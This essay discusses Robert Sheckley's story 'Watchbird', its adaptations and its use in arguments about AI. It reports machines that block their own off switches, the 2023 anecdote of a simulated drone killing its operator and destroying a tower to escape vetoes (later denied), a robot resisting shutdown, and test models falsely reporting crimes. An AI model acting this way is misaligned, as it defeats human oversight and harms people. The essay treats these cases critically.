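Macintyre thinks of a way to stop the watchbirds while half listening to Gelsen. The ruined ecological balance reminds him of the rabbit plague in Australia. As he remembers it, someone found a germ that "attacked only rabbits," mosquitoes spread it, and now hardly any rabbits are left. Gelsen tells him to work on the idea with the other companies' engineers, and the result is the Hawk.

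The analogy overlooks that the germ's biology limited it to rabbits, so the Australians did not have to worry about their sheep. Macintyre's Hawk is also deadly, but it has no such limit. Sheckley describes it as a killing machine that is "at present" drawn to a certain type of living organism, metallic like itself. It also has learning circuits made for hunting, which learn faster than a watchbird's.

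A restricting circuit might have limited the Hawks. Macintyre offered to design one for the watchbirds when the trouble began, but the manufacturers leave it out of the Hawks to save time. People are dying, and the government representative wants the assembly lines running within the week. He warns Gelsen that refusing to carry out the plan will be treason. The manufacturers also leave out remote control because it would be too slow in a chase.

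The Hawks are faster and stronger than the watchbirds, and heavy insulation protects them from shocks, but they destroy 72 watchbirds one day and only 50 the next. Each watchbird passes information to the others as it goes down, and the survivors are learning to take cover. Macintyre is confident that the numbers will pick up. Two days are too few to establish a trend, but if the daily count kept falling at the same rate, the Hawks would destroy fewer than 240 of the thousands of watchbirds, counting from the first of those two days.

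Such a contest also gives designers a stronger reason, with each new hunter, to leave out whatever might slow it down, because it has to beat the last one. Gelsen tells Macintyre to design something that can hunt the Hawks, just in case, and then realizes that it would have to be "even more self-sufficient" than they are. PRIF Blog's *Wenn KI sich verselbständigt* (2026), from a German peace research institute, describes a similar escalation between automated attack and defense systems as conceivable.

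In the last lines, the Hawk discovers that there are other types of living organism, "which had to be murdered." The watchbirds had made the same discovery, which gave them more to protect. They killed people when they mistook ordinary acts for attacks, so a person who did nothing was fairly safe from them, but a Hawk needs no provocation to kill the organisms it has added to its targets.

### Letting the watchbirds run down

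Gelsen asks the meeting to do nothing and let the watchbirds fail, which they will do in six months to a year without repairs. The manufacturers nearly riot in response to his proposal.

They have good reason, because famine has already reached some parts of the country and farmers can neither harvest nor plow. If that lasted a year, the country would lose a full crop in addition to the one standing in the fields. When Macintyre gave him the estimate a little earlier, Gelsen had asked what people were going to eat in six months.

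His plan to wait is less hopeless than it sounds, because it need not mean a year without food. At a thousand strikes a day, the birds could kill at most about 180,000 people in six months or 365,000 in a year, and many of their strikes hit wolves, rabbits and spiders. The famine comes mainly from fear of the birds, which are too few to guard every field. If farmers across the country all harvested on the same morning, most would survive. It would be a terrible thing to ask of them, and nobody in the story suggests it.

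The Hawks' advantage in speed is also uncertain. If there were 5,000 watchbirds, a number invented for this example, and the Hawks destroyed a steady 50 a day, they would need 100 days. That is less than six months, but it is not the immediate rescue the representative wants. If the number destroyed each day kept falling, the watchbirds would wear out before the Hawks could destroy them all.

Given what the meeting knows, the representative is still right to reject waiting as a complete answer, but he wrongly treats the existing Hawk design as the only alternative. The engineers could have built the Hawks without learning circuits, or spent a few more days on a circuit that limited them to hunting watchbirds. More people would have died during a delay, and the meeting could have weighed those deaths against the danger of releasing thousands of learning machines whose only function was to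 kill.

Gelsen might have won that argument, but he instead tells the meeting that people can't cure human problems by mechanization and shouldn't use machines as "judges and teachers and fathers." The representative can't address that objection by changing the design. Gelsen first complains about the missing restricting circuits after the Hawks are in the air, when he talks to Macintyre.

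## How the story has been used in arguments about AI

Gelsen loses the argument over the Hawks, but he has the last line of dialogue, telling Macintyre that this is what comes "of giving a machine the job that was our own responsibility." Most people who have since drawn a lesson about AI from the story either repeat his verdict or blame the definition of murder.

Few arguments about AI have used "Watchbird." Essayists, reviewers and bloggers have written about the story, and producers have adapted it for radio and television, but no research paper or laboratory document appears to rely on it. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, has an article on fiction about machines and other beings whose aims go wrong. It discusses King Midas, the Sorcerer's Apprentice, the *Terminator* films and Isaac Asimov's robots, but not Sheckley. When users of an online forum suggested stories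 about AI alignment, they named Robert Heinlein's talking computer and the film *Ex Machina*, but not "Watchbird."

### Radio and television

The American network ABC broadcast the first adaptation on February 19, 1953, as the eighth of 15 episodes of its radio series *Tales of Tomorrow*, according to the log in OTRR's *Tales of Tomorrow*. *Galaxy*, which had just printed the story, sponsored the series. *Radio Recap* (2024), a blog post on the series, blames the trouble on machines that "don't understand nuances." Tangent Online compares the radio version with George Orwell's *1984* and dates the action to 2003, a year not given in the printed story. The reviewer points out that by the real 2003 the US military was using Predator drones to hunt its enemies. SFFaudio, a site about recorded science fiction, lists two later audio dramas, one from South Africa in 1968 and one from the United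 States in 2000.

The television version, an episode of the 2007 series *Masters of Science Fiction*, made the birds into military drones. The physicist Stephen Hawking, who narrated the series, opens the episode by asking "what will we sacrifice in the name of security?" ABC canceled the series after four episodes, and "Watchbird" first appeared in Canada later that year, according to SF Encyclopedia's entry on the series.

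In this version, an inventor named Charlie Kramer has built the birds for the US armed forces. Soldiers carry implanted chips so that the birds will leave them alone, according to DVD Talk's *Masters of Science Fiction*. The President then wants birds over American cities to cut crime and win votes. Because it is impossible to implant a chip in every American, the birds need a new program that lets them decide whom to stun or kill.

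The chip neatly avoids the problem that Macintyre can't solve, because it exempts people without defining murder. But it works only where someone can list in advance everyone who should be safe, and it would also protect a soldier about to murder a comrade.

According to a review on the Italian site DeBaser, the crisis comes in Baltimore, where officials want the birds to deal with a group they have identified as a terrorist cell. The birds detect no imminent danger and do nothing. The officials treat this as a defect and force Kramer to reprogram the birds, and the violence gets out of control. The machines in Sheckley's story widen the rule themselves, but on television people in authority widen it because the birds did not act against a group the officials wanted stopped. The government representative in the story reasoned similarly when he rejected a machine that would miss 30 percent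 of murders.

The Bedlam Files' *Masters Of Science Fiction* complains that the script plays down the attacks on hunters, fishermen and slaughterhouse workers in favor of clichéd quarrels between Kramer and his boss. That is a fair complaint from anyone who likes the original, since those attacks show how the definition goes wrong. The new plot does cover a danger that Sheckley mostly ignored, that a machine's owners may keep asking it to do more. The DeBaser reviewer concludes that the humans made the error, not the drones.

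### From armed drones to the "rogue drone"

In February 2013, during a public argument about American drone strikes, a reader sent the free text of the story to the website Boing Boing. The site posted it under the title *Robert Sheckley nailed the problem with drones in 1953*, with a long quotation from the manufacturers' first meeting.

Several commenters thought the comparison was wrong. One pointed out that the drones then in the news were remote-controlled aircraft and that a human did the killing. Another replied that the United States was spending heavily on autonomous ones, and that the time to object was before engineers had perfected them. A third said the real problem was that it is probably impossible to make an armed machine do what it should every time. A fourth said the story failed "the laugh test" because its drones had no off switches and counted surgery as murder. The watchbirds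 do have off switches, but they stop people from using them. One commenter joked that human bureaucracies widen their missions in the same way when it gets them a bigger budget.

Three days after the Boing Boing post, *The Law-Giving Machines* (2013), a post on the blog The Late Enlightenment, connected the story to debates about advanced AI. It compares the watchbirds to a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything it can reach into them. The blogger argues that a moral rule can seem suitable for every case and still have consequences nobody foresaw once people build it into powerful enforcers that they can't call back. The comparison illustrates that point well but is poor on motive, because the paperclip maximizer in the usual version of the thought experiment gathers power as a means to its goal, and the watchbirds make no such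 plans.

The same post relates the Hawks to a proposal from some people who expected a "Singularity," a point at which machines improve themselves beyond human control. They suggested building AIs to fight other AIs. The blogger compares the risk to an autoimmune disease, in which the body's defenses attack the body, because the defenders would attack humans if humans fell under their definition of an AI. Sheckley's Hawk makes a slightly different mistake. It widens its list of targets but doesn't mistake people for watchbirds.

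The blogger also notices something the other commentators missed in Gelsen's reaction to the first slaughterhouse attack. Gelsen tells the packers to mechanize, and adds that he never liked that business. He had been reluctant to use the machines at all, but now he is forcing an entire industry to change because he personally disapproves of it and controls the machines that can stop it.

The novelist Alan Dean Foster recommended the story after Axon, the company that makes Tasers, proposed mounting one on a small drone that police could fly at an active shooter. In *Droning On*, Foster (2022) accepted that this could save lives and that a person would be at the controls, but he asked what would happen when the suspect was out of the operator's range. He thought it would be fairly simple to give the drone a description and send it to find and disable the person by itself. He assigned "Watchbird"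 as the day's reading and told readers to watch what goes into the chips of such drones.

In 2023, a news story seemed to confirm these arguments. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, had spoken that May at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in Britain. According to Air Force Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023), in the society's summary Hamilton described a simulated drone whose mission was to destroy enemy air defenses. A human operator gave the final yes or no. The drone treated destroying the missile site as the preferred outcome, so it killed the operator who kept saying no. When its trainers took away points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

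The account spread widely on June 1. That day, a reader on social media recommended "Watchbird", saying that science fiction writers had known about the dangers of automated killing for more than 70 years. Others were suspicious of the account. In the MetaFilter discussion *Wild stuff from this year's Royal Aeronautical Future Combat meeting*, opened by the user They sucked his brains out! (2023), one person asked why anyone would have programmed a simulation in such detail that destroying a tower cut off the drone's orders. Another answered that a battle simulation has to allow friendly equipment to be destroyed, because the enemy might hit it.

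On June 2 an Air Force spokesperson said the service had not run any such simulation. The Royal Aeronautical Society added a notice that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military, as Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) reports. Hamilton said the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to "in order to realise that this is a plausible outcome."

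In any case, the imaginary drone differs from a watchbird in why it attacks. It attacks the operator as a means to another goal, which is also why the chess robot resists shutdown.

### A better definition, or no delegation

Readers who blame the definition agree with Macintyre, who wanted to tell the birds that some things only look like murder. Jesse Willis of SFFaudio reads the story's thesis as "denotation is at the heart of human conflict," where denotation means what a word refers to. Willis finds the technology implausible but considers that unimportant. The main point, for Willis, is that people have to settle the difference between a killing and a murder before they act on either word, and Willis would like those who seek to govern to read the story for that reason.

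Others side with Gelsen. Yasameen Thaer's *A 1953 Sci-Fi Story Predicted Today's Hottest AI Topics* opens with his plea to use machines, but not as judges, teachers and fathers, and connects the story with generative AI. In April 2026 the University of Sydney blog post *Watchbird (1953) by Robert Sheckley* called the story a cautionary tale about technological solutions to human problems. The blogger says its moral is to be careful what you wish for, and calls this "far more cogent than the current babble of talking heads about A.I."

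Pullman accepts both lessons. He objects that the definition of murder is too broad, and argues that people can't pass their responsibility to machines, because machines lack emotions and centuries of human experience. These claims are in tension. If a machine can never understand why a person matters more than a butterfly, narrowing the definition to human beings will spare the fisherman but leave the main fault in place. The machine's lack of human experience matters much less if narrowing the definition is enough.

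The story supports the complaint about the definition more directly, because readers can trace most of the deaths to particular words. Gelsen's verdict is harder to reconcile with the case of the grocer, whom the police could not have saved from Dinelli. If stopping Dinelli was "our own responsibility," people were already failing at it, and a ban on delegating the job would have left the grocer to be shot. *The Law-Giving Machines* raises a related difficulty. Modern states pride themselves on being governed by laws and not by men, but the self-interested people who carry out the laws have always been the weak point, so a machine that can't take a bribe looks like an improvement.

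Gelsen is more persuasive if "responsibility" means answering for what happens. Before the trouble starts, he compares himself to the inventor of dynamite, who thought people would use it only on tree stumps, and says he feels morally responsible because he makes the birds. But after the harvest fails, Monroe's president opens the emergency meeting by announcing that the manufacturers are not responsible, since this was a government project and the government must accept the moral and financial blame. The government's representative neither accepts nor refuses the blame, and says only that they must hurry. Even Gelsen is sending the several dozen lawsuits on his desk to the government "with a prayer." At the end he says he doesn't hold Macintyre responsible and adds, "It's me. It's everyone," which spreads the blame so widely that no one in particular has to act on it.

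The reviewer at SFF Remembrance doubts that Sheckley had a definite lesson in mind, and finds it hard to tell what he is advocating or even opposing. The reviewer likes that the birds save a man from the electric chair, and notes that they later let a patient die. The reviewer sees a general message about hubris and unforeseen consequences but isn't sure that a deeper reading is possible. These doubts are a good reason not to quote Gelsen as if he were Sheckley, especially since Gelsen wonders, shortly before his final verdict, whether he even knows what he means.

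### Wiener, Williamson and Asimov

Three years before the story appeared, the mathematician Norbert Wiener made an argument much like Gelsen's, but more precise, in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He wrote that a decision-making machine that can't learn will be completely literal-minded, so people should not let it decide their conduct until they have examined the rules it acts on. He added that a machine that can learn won't necessarily decide as people would have, or in a way they will accept. Wiener warned that anyone who hands a problem to a machine without realizing this will "cast his responsibility to the winds" and find it coming back on the whirlwind.

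There is no known evidence that Sheckley had read Wiener, and their warnings differ. Gelsen at first objects only to the learning circuits, whereas Wiener worries about machines that learn and machines that don't. Wiener would also let machines make decisions if people had first examined their rules and found them acceptable, a step that everyone at Sheckley's first meeting skips. *AI Alignment*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, traces the theory of the alignment problem to 1960, but Wiener had the main idea a decade earlier.

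Other writers had already imagined protective machines with narrower instructions than the watchbirds'. Asimov's First Law of Robotics, from the 1942 story "Runaround," forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. Home Cinema Choice's *Out of This World* gives the wording of all three laws. A robot under this law would ignore fish, grain and radios, but it would have to respond to the famine, which the watchbirds disregard.

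Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) suggests what the inaction clause might lead to. Its robots, the humanoids, are ordered to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. To carry out the last order, they forbid anything risky and operate on the brains of people who are unhappy with this. Limiting protection to human beings would have prevented most of the disasters in "Watchbird," but not those in Williamson's story, where the trouble comes from the word "harm." The watchbirds, unlike the humanoids, would let a person go skiing, because a fall isn't an attack by another organism. AISafety.info describes another gap in the First Law, taken from Asimov's story "Liar!", in which a robot will hurt someone whether it tells the truth or hides it, and the law provides no way to choose.

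### Fiction as evidence

Hamilton thought a hypothetical case was enough to show a real danger. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had attacked this sort of reasoning in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He argued that an author makes up the events of a story, so they are not a sample of anything that happens. A forecaster can give several outcomes and say how likely each is, but a novelist has to pick one and fill it with detail. Each added detail makes the outcome easier to picture but less likely. AISafety.info likewise advises readers to take such comparisons "as illustrations rather than arguments."

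On this view, readers can't learn how likely a real disaster is from the fall of Sheckley's America. But some of what they learn from the story doesn't depend on likelihood. Anyone can read condition two, notice that it covers a surgeon with a scalpel, and conclude that the rule is wrong. The surgeon doesn't have to exist, just as a lawyer doesn't need a real client to find a loophole in a draft contract. But Sheckley's claim that learning machines would go on to protect cars and the Earth depends on how such machines generalize, which he could only guess at and only experiments can settle.

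*Fiction relevant to AI futurism*, a list from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, generally includes works with enough in them that is "plausible or correctly evocative." In "Watchbird," the machine that detects murderous intent by smelling a person's glands would fail on plausibility, but the manufacturers' failure to ask about mistaken strikes is plausible enough.

Researchers can also use fiction as a source of test questions. For *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani of Google DeepMind had a language model recall moments in 824 works of science fiction and science writing where an AI or robot made a critical decision. The model turned these into 9,056 questions about similar situations, with 53,384 possible answers, including what the fictional machine did and what it could have done instead. People voted on the answers to a smaller set of questions,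 and the researchers measured how often each decision-maker agreed with the voters.

| Who decided | Agreement with human judgments |
|---|---|
| The machines in the fiction | 21.2% |
| A language model on its own | 79.4% |
| The model with a written set of rules | 95.8% |
| The model with a prompt meant to corrupt it | 23.3% |
| The same, with the rules added | 92.3% |

The figure for the fictional machines supports Yudkowsky's argument, because writers need something to go wrong and so their robots choose badly far more often than the models did. The rules came from the same stories, and an automatic process amended them to cover cases the first wording had handled poorly. This is close to Macintyre's plan of adding exceptions, and here it worked. However, the models were answering written questions, many of them about dangers writers had already thought of, while Macintyre needed exceptions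 for cases nobody had imagined.

Stories about dangerous machines may also affect the models trained on them. Anthropic suspected this when its test models reported harmless conduct as if it were a crime. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the wider idea in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training language models from scratch on different amounts of text about AI behaving badly or well. More text about bad behavior made the models behave worse, while more text about good behavior cut their rate of misaligned answers from 45 to 9 percent. Some of the effect remained after later training. The added documents were synthetic, so the experiment does not show how much old science fiction contributes.
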